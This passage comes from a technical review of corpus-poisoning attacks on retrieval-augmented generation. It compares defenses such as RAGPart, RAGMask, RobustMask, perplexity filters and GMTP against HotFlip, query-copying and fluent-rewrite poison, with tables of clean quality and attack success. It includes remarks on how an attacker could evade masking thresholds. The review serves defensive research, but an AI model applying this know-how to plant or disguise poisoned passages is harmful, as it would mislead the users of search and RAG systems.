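| BGE-base | 85.2% | 80.7% | 92.8% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 84.0% | 68.8% | 92.6% | 42.2% |
| BGE-M3 | 82.4% | 67.6% | 94.1% | 19.1% |

E5 did worse than Contriever on six of the seven datasets in the full experiment. Even in the best result, for BGE-M3 on ArguAna, the string's median rank was 15, so a top 20 would include it for at least half of the queries. The median rank was 1 for 28 of the 35 combinations of retriever and dataset.

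Gupta changed both the scoring rule and the kind of attack, so the experiment doesn't show how much of Contriever's usual weakness comes from the dot product. It does show that retrievers can resist gibberish aimed at many unseen queries and still be very vulnerable to gibberish aimed at one known query. BGE-M3's hit rates in the eight-retriever comparison were 21.2% and 6.1%.

ColBERTv2, which compares the query and passage token by token instead of using one vector for each, resisted better. On five of seven datasets, it scored the best relevant passage higher on average than the string. Token-by-token comparison takes more computation, so resistance may sometimes require more computing time rather than a loss of search quality.

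### Poison that resembles relevant text

The argument for a trade-off should be strongest for poison that copies the query, because relevant passages often share the query's words or meaning. Sung and colleagues also ran their isolated-target test of query-copying poison on a modern dense retriever, BGE-small. The table lists it with their three older systems.

| Retriever | SciFact: clean nDCG@10 | SciFact: target exposure at 10 | NFCorpus: clean nDCG@10 | NFCorpus: target exposure at 10 |
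|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-small | 0.713 | 100% | 0.345 | 98.8% |
| BM25 | 0.662 | 100% | 0.308 | 87.6% |
| Hybrid | 0.465 | 100% | 0.267 | 91.0% |
| LSA | 0.295 | 100% | 0.221 | 82.4% |

On SciFact, the best retriever's clean quality was more than double the worst's, but all the retrievers were equally exposed to poisoning. On NFCorpus, the best retriever was the most exposed and the worst was the least. The NFCorpus result fits the argument for a trade-off, but four retrievers on one dataset are weak evidence, and all four had high exposure rates.

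In tests by Pathmanathan and colleagues, HotFlip's hit rate was 77 points lower on GTE Large (a different model from the GTE above) than on Contriever, but the hit rate for fluent rewrites was only 21 points lower. Chang and colleagues used optimized prefixes for known queries to attack eight models, ranging from 110 million to 8 billion parameters, and concluded that stronger embedding models are no safer. Better optimizers may also reduce the advantage some retrievers have against gibberish. *TROPT* (2026) reports that ten passages optimized with GASLITE were enough to reach most queries about Harry Potter in MS MARCO.

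Whether better retrievers are safer depends mostly on the attack. Newer, more accurate models are much harder to fool with a few gibberish passages meant to match everyone's queries. But their better search quality offers little protection against an attacker who knows the query, and may even help that attacker.

This matters for defenses because many researchers test them on Contriever. Suppose a defense blocks 90% of successful poison and lowers clean nDCG by 0.02. Using the Natural Questions results above, it would cut Contriever's hit rate by 85 points, from 94.8% to 9.5%. For the same loss of nDCG, it would cut Qwen3's rate by less than five points, from 5.2% to 0.5%, and it could not lower GTE's at all. A cap on vector length would not block 90% of the poison on a retriever that uses cosine similarity, because length has no effect on that measure.

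Gains against query copying or fluent rewrites are more likely to carry over to newer retrievers, because without a defense these attacks have similarly high hit rates against them. The loss in retrieval quality might still be larger, because a newer retriever places more relevant passages near the top, and a defense that disturbs the ranking can push more of them down.

### Hardening one retriever

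Comparing different retrievers can't show what it costs to make a particular retriever safer. Better models may have better training data, which could improve both search and resistance. An operator with a fixed model and budget could still face a trade-off. These invented figures show how both can be true:

| Retriever | Clean nDCG@10 | Poison hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 0.50 | 90% |
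| Older model, hardened | 0.47 | 60% |
| Newer model | 0.65 | 20% |
| Newer model, hardened | 0.62 | 10% |

The newer model is better and safer than the older one, yet hardening costs each of them 0.03.

The usual way to harden a model is adversarial training, in which developers create attacks during training and teach the model to handle them. Much of the theory comes from image classification. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's error under attack into two parts:

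robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without an attack. Boundary error is the share of inputs that it gets right but that are close enough to its decision boundary for an attacker to change the answer. The TRADES training method has one term for each error and a parameter λ that sets the balance between them.

They give an example where the two parts conflict. It divides the line from 0 to 1 into strips of width ε. The correct label alternates between negative and positive from one strip to the next, and the attacker can move any point by up to ε.

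| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels every strip correctly | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Always answers "positive" | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The accurate classifier gets every point wrong under attack because every point is within ε of a strip with the other label. The crude classifier is wrong half the time, but an attacker can't make it worse. Accuracy and robustness conflict here because the strips are so narrow. If the two classes were further apart, a classifier could place its boundary in the gap and make no errors, with or without an attack.

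By the same reasoning, retrievers that resist poison should search less well when the poison closely resembles relevant passages. HotFlip gibberish is far from any relevant passage in form, so a retriever could in principle learn to reject it and keep everything else. But a fluent passage that says cooked rice keeps for three weeks is very close to one that says it keeps for a day, so a retriever that ranks the false passage lower is likely to rank the correct one lower too.

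The split also works for added passages. When Sung and colleagues attacked BM25 on SciFact, the share of queries with relevant evidence in the top ten fell from 80% to 74%, so the natural error is 20%, the boundary error is 6%, and the robust error, their sum, is 26%. This equation would hold whether or not training could reduce both parts at once, so experiments are needed to show whether there's a trade-off.

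### What adversarial training costs a ranking model

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models*, adapted the split to ranking. In their version, natural error counts documents that the model puts at the wrong rank. Boundary error counts documents at the right rank that an attacker could move with permitted edits. Their method, PIAT, minimizes

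λ × (ranking loss on clean data) + (1 − λ) × (change in the ranking when documents are edited)

The tests used MS MARCO and models that rerank BM25's top 100 passages. For each of 1,000 queries, the attacker tried to raise the rank of nine passages by replacing up to 20 words in each with synonyms. These are the results for BERT, a widely used language model, with whichever of PIAT's three versions had the best quality when there was no attack.

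| Training | Clean MRR@10 | MRR@10 under attack | Edited passages that rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.3831 | 0.3225 | 92.1% |
| Random synonym changes | 0.3705 | 0.3315 | 63.2% |
| Plain adversarial training | 0.3743 | 0.3451 | 55.1% |
| PIAT | 0.3910 | 0.3705 | 38.3% |

Plain adversarial training lowered clean MRR@10 by 0.0088, about 2% of the original score. CertDR, which provides a mathematical guarantee about the top results, lowered the clean score much more, to 0.3202. PIAT improved both clean quality and resistance, including on the two other neural models tested.

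PIAT's gain in clean quality may come from an extra training signal rather than from resistance itself. The method also learns from passages without relevance labels, by comparing the model's rankings of them before and after the edits. A standard model given some other way to learn from the same passages might have improved too. Even with PIAT, resistance fell considerably for little gain in search when Liu and colleagues moved λ far toward clean quality, and moving it far the other way did the reverse. A better training method can thus shift the whole trade-off curve without removing the trade-off.

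Much of the same team later studied dense retrievers in *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (Liu, de Rijke and colleagues, 2025). They trained BERT models, all under 100 million parameters, with four methods and different amounts of data. At a fixed model and data size, standard training gave the worst robustness. Adding difficult irrelevant passages to the training data improved both robustness and search quality. Adversarial training gave the best robustness but reduced search quality.

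The best combinations form a Pareto frontier, the set of models that can't improve on one measure without getting worse on the other. Most standard methods fell short of it. Adjusting the weight on each goal during training brought adversarially trained models close to the frontier and yielded up to 2.5 times as much benefit from increases in scale.

More data helped robustness most, while larger models mainly helped search quality. From these trends, Liu and colleagues estimate that improving a leading 7-billion-parameter retriever by 10% in both robustness and search quality would take a 175-billion-parameter model and ten times the training data. The estimate extrapolates from models at most about an eightieth of that retriever's size, so it is more an illustration than a forecast. For models without adversarial training, resistance to attack was too erratic to fit any scaling law.

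These results bear only indirectly on corpus poisoning. In both studies, the attacker edits existing passages by swapping in synonyms, which is much more restrictive than adding new passages. The 2025 robustness score also averages resistance to attack with performance on BEIR datasets unlike the training data. A method could therefore score well partly because it searches unfamiliar collections better, which an operator would count as clean quality.

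### RAGuard's retrained retriever

The retrained retriever in RAGuard comes closer to a direct test. Kumar and colleagues started with a small sentence encoder called MiniLM and trained two versions with the same settings. Each training example had a query q, its genuine passage d⁺ and a passage to rank lower, d⁻. The loss was

max(0, sim(q, d⁻) − sim(q, d⁺) + 0.2)

so training stops pushing once the genuine passage scores at least 0.2 higher. For the ordinary version, d⁻ was a random clean passage. For the hardened version, d⁻ was a poisoned rewrite of the genuine passage in 30% of examples. A language model had written these rewrites by adding false statements, reversing facts or corrupting the reasoning.

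The table gives the results on Natural Questions without RAGuard's other layer, which filters passages after retrieval. An attack succeeds if a poisoned passage outranks the genuine one and misleads the language model. The counts were calculated from the published rates and the number of queries open to attack.

| Corpus | Recall@5: ordinary | Recall@5: hardened | Successful attacks: ordinary | Successful attacks: hardened |
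|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 0.282 | 0.301 | – | – |
| 5% poison | 0.268 | 0.323 | 2 of 33 (6.1%) | 3 of 33 (9.1%) |
| 10% poison | 0.259 | 0.319 | 7 of 69 (10.1%) | 5 of 69 (7.2%) |
| 20% poison | 0.256 | 0.327 | 4 of 139 (2.9%) | 9 of 139 (6.5%) |
| 30% poison | 0.256 | 0.318 | 10 of 190 (5.3%) | 13 of 190 (6.8%) |

The top row shows no loss of clean quality. Hardening raised recall by 0.019, or 19 queries in 1,000, and left MRR almost unchanged (0.200 and 0.201). But there's little sign that it made the retriever safer. Attack success fell only at the 10% ratio, by two queries, and rose at the other three. Across all four ratios, the hardened version let through 30 attacks and the ordinary one 23. With counts this small and one training run per version, the difference could easily be due to chance.

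The higher recall may not mean that the hardened retriever searches better in general. Kumar and colleagues warn that it may have partly memorized which passages go with its training queries. They computed recall over the whole 1,000-query dataset, so the test may well have included some of those queries. The hardened retriever also had higher recall on every poisoned corpus than on the clean one. Adding passages can't raise a relevant passage's rank, so the corpora probably differed in some other way too.

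In a second test on NFCorpus, with 30% of the corpus poisoned, attacks succeeded 0.8% of the time against the ordinary version and 0.7% against the hardened one. Clean recall@5 was 0.019 for the ordinary version and 0.018 for the hardened one. Both retrievers missed the genuine passage for about 98% of queries, so any loss of search quality from hardening would be nearly impossible to detect.

A more informative experiment would keep the test queries out of training and give both versions the same genuine passages. It would also vary the share of poisoned examples to trace a trade-off curve, and attack each version with new poison optimized against it. RAGuard's training poison consists entirely of rewrites by a language model, and Kumar and colleagues do not test gradient-based attacks.

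## What do defenses that split or mask passages cost?

Operators can defend a retriever without retraining it by changing the text it receives. Pathmanathan and colleagues published two such defenses, RAGPart and RAGMask, in December 2025. RAGPart breaks each passage into pieces so that a planted string can't dominate the whole, and RAGMask tries to find the string and remove it. According to the paper's appendix, the share of Natural Questions queries with a relevant passage in the results, averaged over four retrievers, falls from 74% to 49% with RAGPart and to 61% with RAGMask. The paper's summary nonetheless describes both as "preserving utility under benign conditions".

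Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, surveyed 21 published evaluations of defenses for RAG and found that 12 gave no false-positive rate (the share of clean passages a defense wrongly rejects) at the setting the defense would use in practice.

### Splitting: RAGPart

RAGPart has two settings, the number of fragments (N) and the number averaged together (k). The main results use N = 5 and k = 3.

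1. Cut every passage into N fragments and run the passage encoder on each one separately.
2. For every way of choosing k of the N fragments, average their vectors. There are ten ways to choose three from five, so each passage gets ten vectors.
3. When a query arrives, search ten times, once for each choice of fragments.
4. Return the passages that win a majority vote across the ten lists.

A small example with two-dimensional vectors shows both the benefit and the harm. Let the vector for the rice query be (1, 0), so that a passage's dot product with it is just the passage's first coordinate. Three passages compete for one place in the results:

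- A food-safety page answers the question in one fragment, with vector (0.9, 0.4). Its other four fragments discuss rice more generally, at (0.3, 0.9).
- An advertisement has the query planted in one fragment, also at (0.9, 0.4). The other four are about plastic boxes, at (0.1, 1.0).
- A general page about leftovers has all five fragments at (0.4, 0.9).

| Passage | Average of three, with the strong fragment | Average of three, without it |
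|---|---|---|
| Food-safety page | (0.50, 0.73) | (0.30, 0.90) |
| Advertisement | (0.37, 0.80) | (0.10, 1.00) |
| Leftovers page | (0.40, 0.90) | (0.40, 0.90) |

Six of the ten choices include the planted fragment, but even in those, averaging lowers the advertisement's score to 0.37, below that of the leftovers page. The food-safety page comes first in six lists and narrowly wins the vote, since a page that doesn't answer the question comes first in the other four.

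Suppose the collection also has a storage guide with one fragment on rice and four on other foods. If those four also have vectors of (0.1, 1.0), the guide's ten averages are identical to the advertisement's, and RAGPart rejects it too. The method depends on a passage staying on the subject of its best sentence. Karpukhin and colleagues' passage about the actor who played "the villain Sauron" is relevant but could be rejected for this reason.

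Pathmanathan and colleagues also analyze the vote mathematically. They assume that an average counts as poisoned only if it contains at least two poisoned fragments. When a passage has exactly two, the share of choices that include both is

k(k − 1) / (N(N − 1)) = (3 × 2) / (5 × 4) = 30%

The poisoned passage gets less than half of the votes, so it is not selected. A naive version of the defense joins the three pieces of text before encoding them, and the paper assumes that one poisoned fragment is then enough to spoil the result. Nine of the ten possible combinations contain at least one poisoned fragment, so the attack succeeds. The paper acknowledges that this argument gives no guarantee in practice. Search systems return several passages, and a poisoned one only has to be among them.

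### Masking: RAGMask

RAGMask leaves the index alone and works on the candidates for each query:

1. Retrieve more passages than the system needs.
2. Hide a stretch of m tokens in a candidate and measure its similarity to the query again. Repeat for each stretch.
3. If hiding a stretch lowers the similarity by more than a threshold δ, treat that stretch as suspicious and remove it.
4. Score the candidates again on the text that remains, and return the best.

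A planted query fails this test because the passage's similarity to the user's question depends on it. The sentence that answers the question may fail for the same reason. If RAGMask removes "cooked rice keeps for a day in the fridge" from a page whose other sentences are about reheating, the page drops in the ranking.

### The loss on clean collections

These are the percentages of queries with a relevant passage in the results when there is no poison.

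| Retriever | NQ: no defense | NQ: RAGPart | NQ: RAGMask | FiQA: no defense | FiQA: RAGPart | FiQA: RAGMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 78 | 54 | 69 | 58 | 36 | 41 |
| ANCE | 55 | 18 | 35 | 33 | 17 | 20 |
| Multilingual E5 | 94 | 76 | 80 | 79 | 60 | 67 |
| GTE Large | 69 | 49 | 59 | 64 | 43 | 47 |
| Average | 74.0 | 49.3 | 60.8 | 58.5 | 39.0 | 43.8 |

Both defenses lower the success rate of every retriever on both datasets, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the drop. ANCE's rate drops the most. On Natural Questions, RAGPart reduces ANCE's successful queries by two-thirds and multilingual E5's by about a fifth.

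The next table gives poison hit rates, in percent, averaged over the same four retrievers.

| Attack | NQ: no defense | NQ: RAGPart | NQ: RAGMask | FiQA: no defense | FiQA: RAGPart | FiQA: RAGMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 44.0 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 53.5 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HotFlip, tokens scattered | 40.3 | 3.3 | 5.5 | 53.3 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Query copied | 70.5 | 1.3 | 6.3 | 63.3 | 0.5 | 3.3 |
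| Fluent rewrite | 80.3 | 5.3 | 6.8 | 89.5 | 8.8 | 6.0 |

The hit rate stays in single digits for nearly every retriever and attack. The exceptions are fluent rewrites against RAGPart on FiQA, which reach 11% for Contriever and 14% for multilingual E5. HotFlip is weak against the newer retrievers, but that doesn't explain the good results, since both defenses also held up when the attack ran for longer.

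The defenses separate poison from relevant passages, but imperfectly. On Natural Questions, RAGPart keeps two-thirds of the relevant hits and about a fifteenth of the hits from fluent rewrites. RAGMask keeps 82% and 8%, respectively.

Suppose an operator considers a lost relevant passage and a poisoned result equally bad, and the clean loss applies to every query. RAGPart loses 24.75 relevant hits per 100 queries and prevents 75 poisoned results for every 100 queries that attackers target with a fluent rewrite. It therefore breaks even when attackers target 33% of all queries, and RAGMask breaks even at 18%. If a poisoned result does ten times as much harm as a missed passage, the break-even points fall to 3.3% and 1.8%, which is still a high share for an ordinary search system.

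### Where RAGPart's protection comes from

Pathmanathan and colleagues compared RAGPart with the naive version on FiQA. They also tried an "intersection" rule, which is stricter than the majority vote because a passage has to appear in every list. The results are averages over the four retrievers, with N = 5 and k = 3.

| Method | Queries with a relevant passage | Poison hits, fluent rewrite |
|---|---|---|
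| No defense | 58.5% | 89.5% |
| Naive, majority vote | 51.3% | 64.5% |
| Naive, intersection | 33.5% | 23.0% |
| RAGPart, majority vote | 39.0% | 8.8% |
| RAGPart, intersection | 21.5% | 3.0% |

RAGPart with a vote beats the naive method with an intersection on both clean quality and robustness, so averaging vectors improves on joining text. The naive method with a vote loses much less clean quality but stops little of the poison. In one appendix table, RAGPart appears to preserve more clean quality than the naive method under majority voting, but the naive scores listed there are those for the intersection.

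A second experiment varied N and k on FiQA with fluent rewrites. Each cell gives the percentage of queries with a relevant passage, then the poison hit rate.

| | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N = 5 | 53 / 15 | 60 / 14 | 60 / 7 | – |
| N = 10 | 44 / 19 | 45 / 14 | 41 / 5 | 39 / 1 |
| N = 15 | – / 15 | 33 / 15 | 30 / 8 | 28 / 1 |
| N = 20 | 26 / 20 | 26 / 9 | 24 / 4 | 24 / 1 |

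Cutting passages more finely greatly reduces clean quality. At k = 3, going from five fragments to 20 lowers clean quality by 34 points and poison hits by only five. A 100-word passage in 20 pieces has five words per piece, often too few for an encoder to identify the subject. Averaging more of the fragments reduces poison with little or no loss of clean quality. Pathmanathan and colleagues therefore recommend a low N and a high k.

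With five fragments (N = 5), the best setting is k = 5, which has the same clean score as k = 3 and lets through half as much poison. But averaging all five fragments gives each passage only one vector, so there is nothing to vote on. The same is true of N = 10 and k = 10, where the hit rate is 1%. Both settings fail the mathematical condition for winning the vote, because the only average includes every poisoned fragment. Most of the protection in this test therefore seems to come from averaging, and the vote may add little. The test would be worth repeating on the other retrievers, since a version without the vote is far simpler to run.

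### RAGMask's trade-off curve

A trade-off curve shows the pairs of clean quality and poison hit rate that an operator can get by adjusting a defense. RAGMask's main adjustment is the threshold δ. At a higher δ, a stretch of text must affect the similarity more before RAGMask removes it. These results are again for fluent rewrites on FiQA, in percent.

| Threshold δ | m = 10: relevant | m = 10: poison | m = 25: relevant | m = 25: poison |
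|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 66 | 7 | 66 | 6 |
| 0.05 | 73 | 28 | 71 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 74 | 49 | 74 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 74 | 57 | 74 | 57 |

With ten-token masks, the curve starts at 66% relevant hits and 7% poison hits. The first increase in δ raises relevant hits by seven points and poison hits by 21. The second adds one more point of relevant hits and another 21 points of poison hits. After that, only poison hits rise, so there is no reason to increase δ further.

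Masks of 25 tokens give a better trade-off. At δ = 0.05, clean quality is five points higher than at the strictest setting, while the poison hit rate rises by only three points. At δ = 0.1, there is no measurable loss of clean quality, and the poison hit rate is still only 22%. Longer masks likely work better because a fluent rewrite spreads its resemblance to the query over whole sentences, so hiding ten tokens at a time changes too little to trigger the test. The main results appear to use m = 10 and δ = 0.01, which an operator could probably improve on.

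By the same reasoning, an attacker who knows m and δ could adapt by writing a passage in which every stretch contributes a little and none contributes more than δ. The scattered HotFlip tokens come closer to this, and RAGMask worked well against them, but the attack didn't optimize them to stay under the threshold.

### Figures that don't match

The column headings in the main results give different mask lengths for RAGMask, m = 1 for the clean scores and m = 10 for the poison hit rates. If the headings are correct, the two sets of results come from different versions of the defense, and no operator could get both at once. The practical difference may be small. Multilingual E5 scores 67% on FiQA in the column headed m = 1, and the threshold test gives 66% for m = 10 at the strictest setting. The m = 1 heading could also be a typo for m = 10.

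The baseline for the threshold and fragment tests is also uncertain. Pathmanathan and colleagues report it as 74% but don't name the retriever. The retriever is probably multilingual E5, which has the same RAGPart scores (53% and 60%) and the same undefended poison hit rate (95%) in the main results. But the main results give its undefended clean score as 79%, so RAGPart's 60% is a loss of either 14 or 19 points.

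The results at δ = 0.5 give some support for 74%. RAGMask's clean score there is 74% for every mask length, as expected if the threshold were too loose to remove anything. But if nothing were removed, the poison hit rate should also return to 95%, and it is 57% for every mask length. Perhaps these tests used a different sample of queries or a weaker set of poisoned passages. If the undefended hit rate in these tests was 57%, the defense still works at the strict settings, but it prevents far fewer hits than a comparison with 95% implies.

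### A masking defense that costs much less

*RobustMask* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a defense for rerankers, also hides parts of a passage but loses almost no clean quality. It hides a random share of a candidate passage's words, scores what is left, repeats this with 50 to 200 random masks, and averages the scores. The attacks it was tested against change at most 5% of an existing passage, or about three words in an average MS MARCO passage of 58 words. A mask that hides 60% of the words will hide all three about 22% of the time, and one that hides 90% will do so about 73% of the time.

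The table shows results for a reranker built on BERT. TREC DL 2019 has 43 queries on MS MARCO passages, with much fuller relevance judgments. The last two columns give attack success for the top ten on those queries when the attacker stuffs the passage with the query or swaps important words.

| Words hidden | MS MARCO: clean MRR@10 | TREC DL: clean MRR@10 | TREC DL: clean nDCG@10 | Query stuffing | Word swaps |
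|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.343 | 0.857 | 0.712 | 92.9% | 78.6% |
| 30% | 0.340 | 0.845 | 0.717 | 64.3% | 38.1% |
| 60% | 0.341 | 0.836 | 0.715 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 90% | – | – | – | 11.9% | 23.8% |

(A caption labels the attack figures "defense success rate", but the discussion treats them as attack success, and if the caption were right, the defense would make things worse.) MRR on TREC DL falls by 0.021, which is less than the effect of one query losing its top result, so the clean loss at 60% is close to zero.

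Retrieval quality is least documented where the protection is strongest. Liu and colleagues compare clean scores only up to the setting that hides 60% of the words. They also give no clean scores for BGE, the other model they protected, with the defense on. Hiding 90% of the words reduced the success rate of all four attacks they tried on BGE to 0%, but a reranker that made no use of the passage would also reach 0%, so that result can't be interpreted without a clean score.

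Retraining is probably a large part of why RobustMask loses so much less retrieval quality than RAGMask at the settings with clean scores. Liu and colleagues trained their reranker on masked text, whereas RAGPart and RAGMask give ordinary retrievers fragments and gapped passages that they may never have been trained on. Results for CertDR, the older defense with a mathematical guarantee, also suggest that retraining matters. CertDR averages scores over random synonym changes. It lowered MRR@10 on MS MARCO from 0.343 to 0.195 without training on altered text, but only to 0.319 with such training.

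RobustMask may not do as well against corpus poisoning. Its guarantee covers passages that start outside the top results and change by a limited number of words. An attacker who adds a new passage writes all of it, so there is no harmless original to recover by hiding a few words.

### Computing costs

RAGPart does most of its computation before any query arrives. Pathmanathan and colleagues give an example with a million passages, each split into five fragments, and an encoder that uses a billion operations per fragment. Encoding the fragments takes 5 × 10¹⁵ operations, and averaging the vectors adds 1.5 × 10¹⁰. The naive version encodes ten combinations of three fragments per passage, which takes 3 × 10¹⁶ operations, six times as many. By the same accounting, encoding the undivided passages would also take 5 × 10¹⁵, so RAGPart adds almost no computation at this stage.

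The extra load comes during search, because with ten vectors per passage, an index of Natural Questions grows from 2.7 million vectors to 27 million. The number of combinations per passage rises quickly with N, reaching 3,003 for N = 15 and k = 5. An operator who ranks by dot product can avoid much of the storage by keeping only the fragment vectors and averaging their scores, which gives the same result. Setting k equal to N avoids the problem because it leaves only one combination per passage.

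RAGMask adds nothing to the index but needs new encoder runs for every query. If passages are 100 tokens long and the system checks 20 candidates with ten-token masks, it needs 10 × 20 = 200 runs, plus another round to score the cleaned text. An ordinary search needs one run, for the query. Masks of 25 tokens reduce the 200 runs to 80 and also do better on the trade-off curve. RobustMask needs even more computation, at 5,000 to 20,000 reranker runs for 100 candidates, although the runs can go in parallel and the model is small.

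### False passages on the right subject

RAGPart and RAGMask address attacks that add text to a document so that it matches a query it would not normally match. Pathmanathan and colleagues give the example of a seller who wants a product to appear in unrelated searches. Their fluent rewrites also fit this description, since each starts from an irrelevant document.

Pathmanathan and colleagues concede that neither defense can handle a passage such as "The capital of France is Berlin" when the query asks for the capital of France. Every part of that passage is on topic, so averaging its fragments doesn't dilute anything, and masking affects it the same way it affects the true version. Since a retriever can't distinguish the true version from the false one, they conclude that the language model's side of the system has to handle such passages. Kumar and Sahaym likewise leave fluent falsehoods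 from legitimate sources out of the attacks they consider.

This is a large exception because PoisonedRAG's false texts are already on the right subject. In Zou and colleagues' tests, many of them reached the top five even without the copied question in front, so a defense that removed the question perfectly could still leave much of the attack working. The low hit rates for copied queries are therefore weak evidence about PoisonedRAG, even though the two attacks are constructed similarly.

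Pathmanathan and colleagues suggest that developers could try to stop such passages at retrieval by training the retriever on more passages that look relevant but aren't. RAGuard's similar approach, retraining on false rewrites of genuine passages, didn't clearly reduce the number of successful attacks.

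## What do filters and rerankers cost?

Filters and rerankers work on the results of an ordinary search and don't change the index. Their published effects on retrieval quality on clean data range from a slight gain to a loss of more than four-fifths of nDCG@10. Filtering out improbable text reduces quality the least, by almost nothing, but it misses poisoned text that is fluent.

### Rejecting passages that repeat the query

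The filter that Sung and colleagues tested scores each passage d by its weighted coverage of the query q:

C(q, d) = (total weight of the query's words that appear in d) / (total weight of all the query's words)

Very common words don't count, and rarer words have larger weights. The filter rejects a passage if C is at or above a threshold τ. It works down a list of 50 candidates until ten have passed.

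For the query about cooked rice, suppose the weights are 5 for "fridge", 4 each for "cooked" and "rice", 2 for "keep" and 1 for "long", for a total of 16. A page that mentions cooked rice and the fridge has a coverage of 13/16, or 0.81, so it passes at τ = 0.95. At τ = 0.40, the filter rejects any page that contains both "rice" and "fridge" (9/16, or 0.56), which rules out nearly every page that could answer the question.

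The table shows the two ends of the trade-off for the hybrid retriever, with five poisoned passages per query.

| Dataset | Threshold | Clean nDCG@10 | Target exposure, full query copied | Target exposure, four words copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | No filter | 0.465 | 100% | 94.0% |
| SciFact | 0.95 | 0.440 | 0% | 78.0% |
| SciFact | 0.40 | 0.082 | 0% | 5.3% |
| NFCorpus | No filter | 0.267 | 91.0% | 90.1% |
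| NFCorpus | 0.95 | 0.134 | 0% | 22.3% |
| NFCorpus | 0.40 | 0.065 | 0% | 0.3% |

No threshold suits both datasets because NFCorpus queries are much shorter. If a query has two usable words of equal weight, coverage can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so every threshold above 0.5 rejects all passages that contain both words. Even the loosest filter therefore removes many of the best matches. On SciFact's longer queries, a threshold of 0.95 barely lowers retrieval quality, but it misses poison that copies four query words, which cover only about 55% of an average query. A threshold low enough to catch that poison also removes the many genuine passages with similar coverage.

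On NFCorpus, the filter lowered nDCG@10 even during an attack, from 0.160 to 0.138 at τ = 0.95 when the poison contained a copy of the full query. This filter would not raise average nDCG on NFCorpus at any attack rate, so an operator would have to justify it by the harm that poisoned passages do once someone reads them.

### Rejecting improbable text

A perplexity filter uses a language model to measure how predictable a passage is:

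perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × [log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_n])

Here p_i is the probability the model assigned to the i-th token, given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50. The filter rejects passages whose perplexity exceeds a set limit.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared a perplexity filter, a limit on vector length and their own method, GMTP, in *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP*. They used 200 queries per dataset and replaced each rejected passage with the next candidate. The table gives their results for the MS MARCO version of Contriever. The gibberish attack is PoisonedRAG with 30 tokens optimized by HotFlip. The more fluent attack is AdvDecoding, which uses a language model to propose plausible tokens and targets any query containing the word "iPhone".

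| Filter | Clean nDCG@10: NQ | HotpotQA | MS MARCO | Gibberish poison removed | More fluent poison removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.488 | 0.604 | 0.515 | – | – |
| Perplexity | 0.494 | 0.602 | 0.505 | 99.8–100% | 2.1–86.7% |
| Vector length | 0.425 | 0.383 | 0.432 | 100% | 95.3–100% |
| GMTP | 0.452 | 0.519 | 0.386 | 98.7–99.4% | 96.7–100% |

Perplexity filtering barely reduced retrieval quality on clean collections and removed nearly all the gibberish poison. It removed 86.7% of the more fluent poison on Natural Questions but only 2.1% on MS MARCO.

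Other attacks produce poison that is more predictable than genuine text. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) reports an average perplexity of 29.0 for clean Natural Questions passages and 12.2 for passages made by the DEJA attack. The clean passages also varied far more, with a standard deviation of 101.1 against 2.1. On FiQA, a filter for high perplexity missed every DEJA passage. Rejecting unusually predictable text instead would remove some of the most clearly written genuine passages.

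*ADMIT* (2025), an attack on fact-checking systems, reports a similar result. Perplexity had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.23. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned passage looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. At 0.23, the clean passage usually looked more suspicious. The filter wrongly flagged over 60% of clean passages and missed over 80% of poisoned ones.

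A perplexity filter with a respectable AUC can still miss all the poison when false alarms are kept low. Kumar and Sahaym tested one on the passages released with PoisonedRAG for Natural Questions. Its AUC was 0.773 with the question copied in front of the passage and 0.729 without it. They set the limit at the 99th percentile for clean search results, to keep false alarms near 1%, and no poisoned passage exceeded it. The poison was only a little less predictable than typical clean text, so catching it would take a lower limit, which would also reject more clean passages.

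Kim and colleagues' filter removed nearly all PoisonedRAG passages because those passages contained HotFlip tokens. The PoisonedRAG passages that Kumar and Sahaym's filter missed had either only a copy of the question added in front or nothing at all.

The filter on vector length removed almost all poison of both kinds on Contriever, but clean nDCG on HotpotQA fell by more than a third. The limit may have been too low, because Kim and colleagues rejected any passage with a vector longer than 1.7, which is about the average length Li and colleagues found for ordinary Contriever passages. If the two versions of the model are similar, the filter was rejecting a large share of normal text. HotFlip passages had vectors about five times as long, so a much higher limit should still catch them. Zhong and colleagues' cap, which shortens long vectors instead of removing the passages, reduced retrieval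 quality less at nearly the same limit.

### Masking the words that matter most

GMTP looks for improbable words only where they affect the search result. For each passage in the top ten, it works as follows:

1. Use the retriever's gradients to find the tokens that most affect the passage's similarity to the query. Keep up to ten.
2. Hide these tokens and have BERT estimate the probability of each original token from its context.
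3. Average the five lowest probabilities.
4. Reject the passage if this average is below a threshold, set at a tenth of the average for 1,000 passages known to be relevant.

On Natural Questions with Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever, the threshold is about 2%. PoisonedRAG passages averaged 0.02% and relevant ones 29%, so the two groups are usually far apart. GMTP caught AdvDecoding passages that the perplexity filter missed because these passages are fairly fluent overall, but the words that get them retrieved still fit badly.

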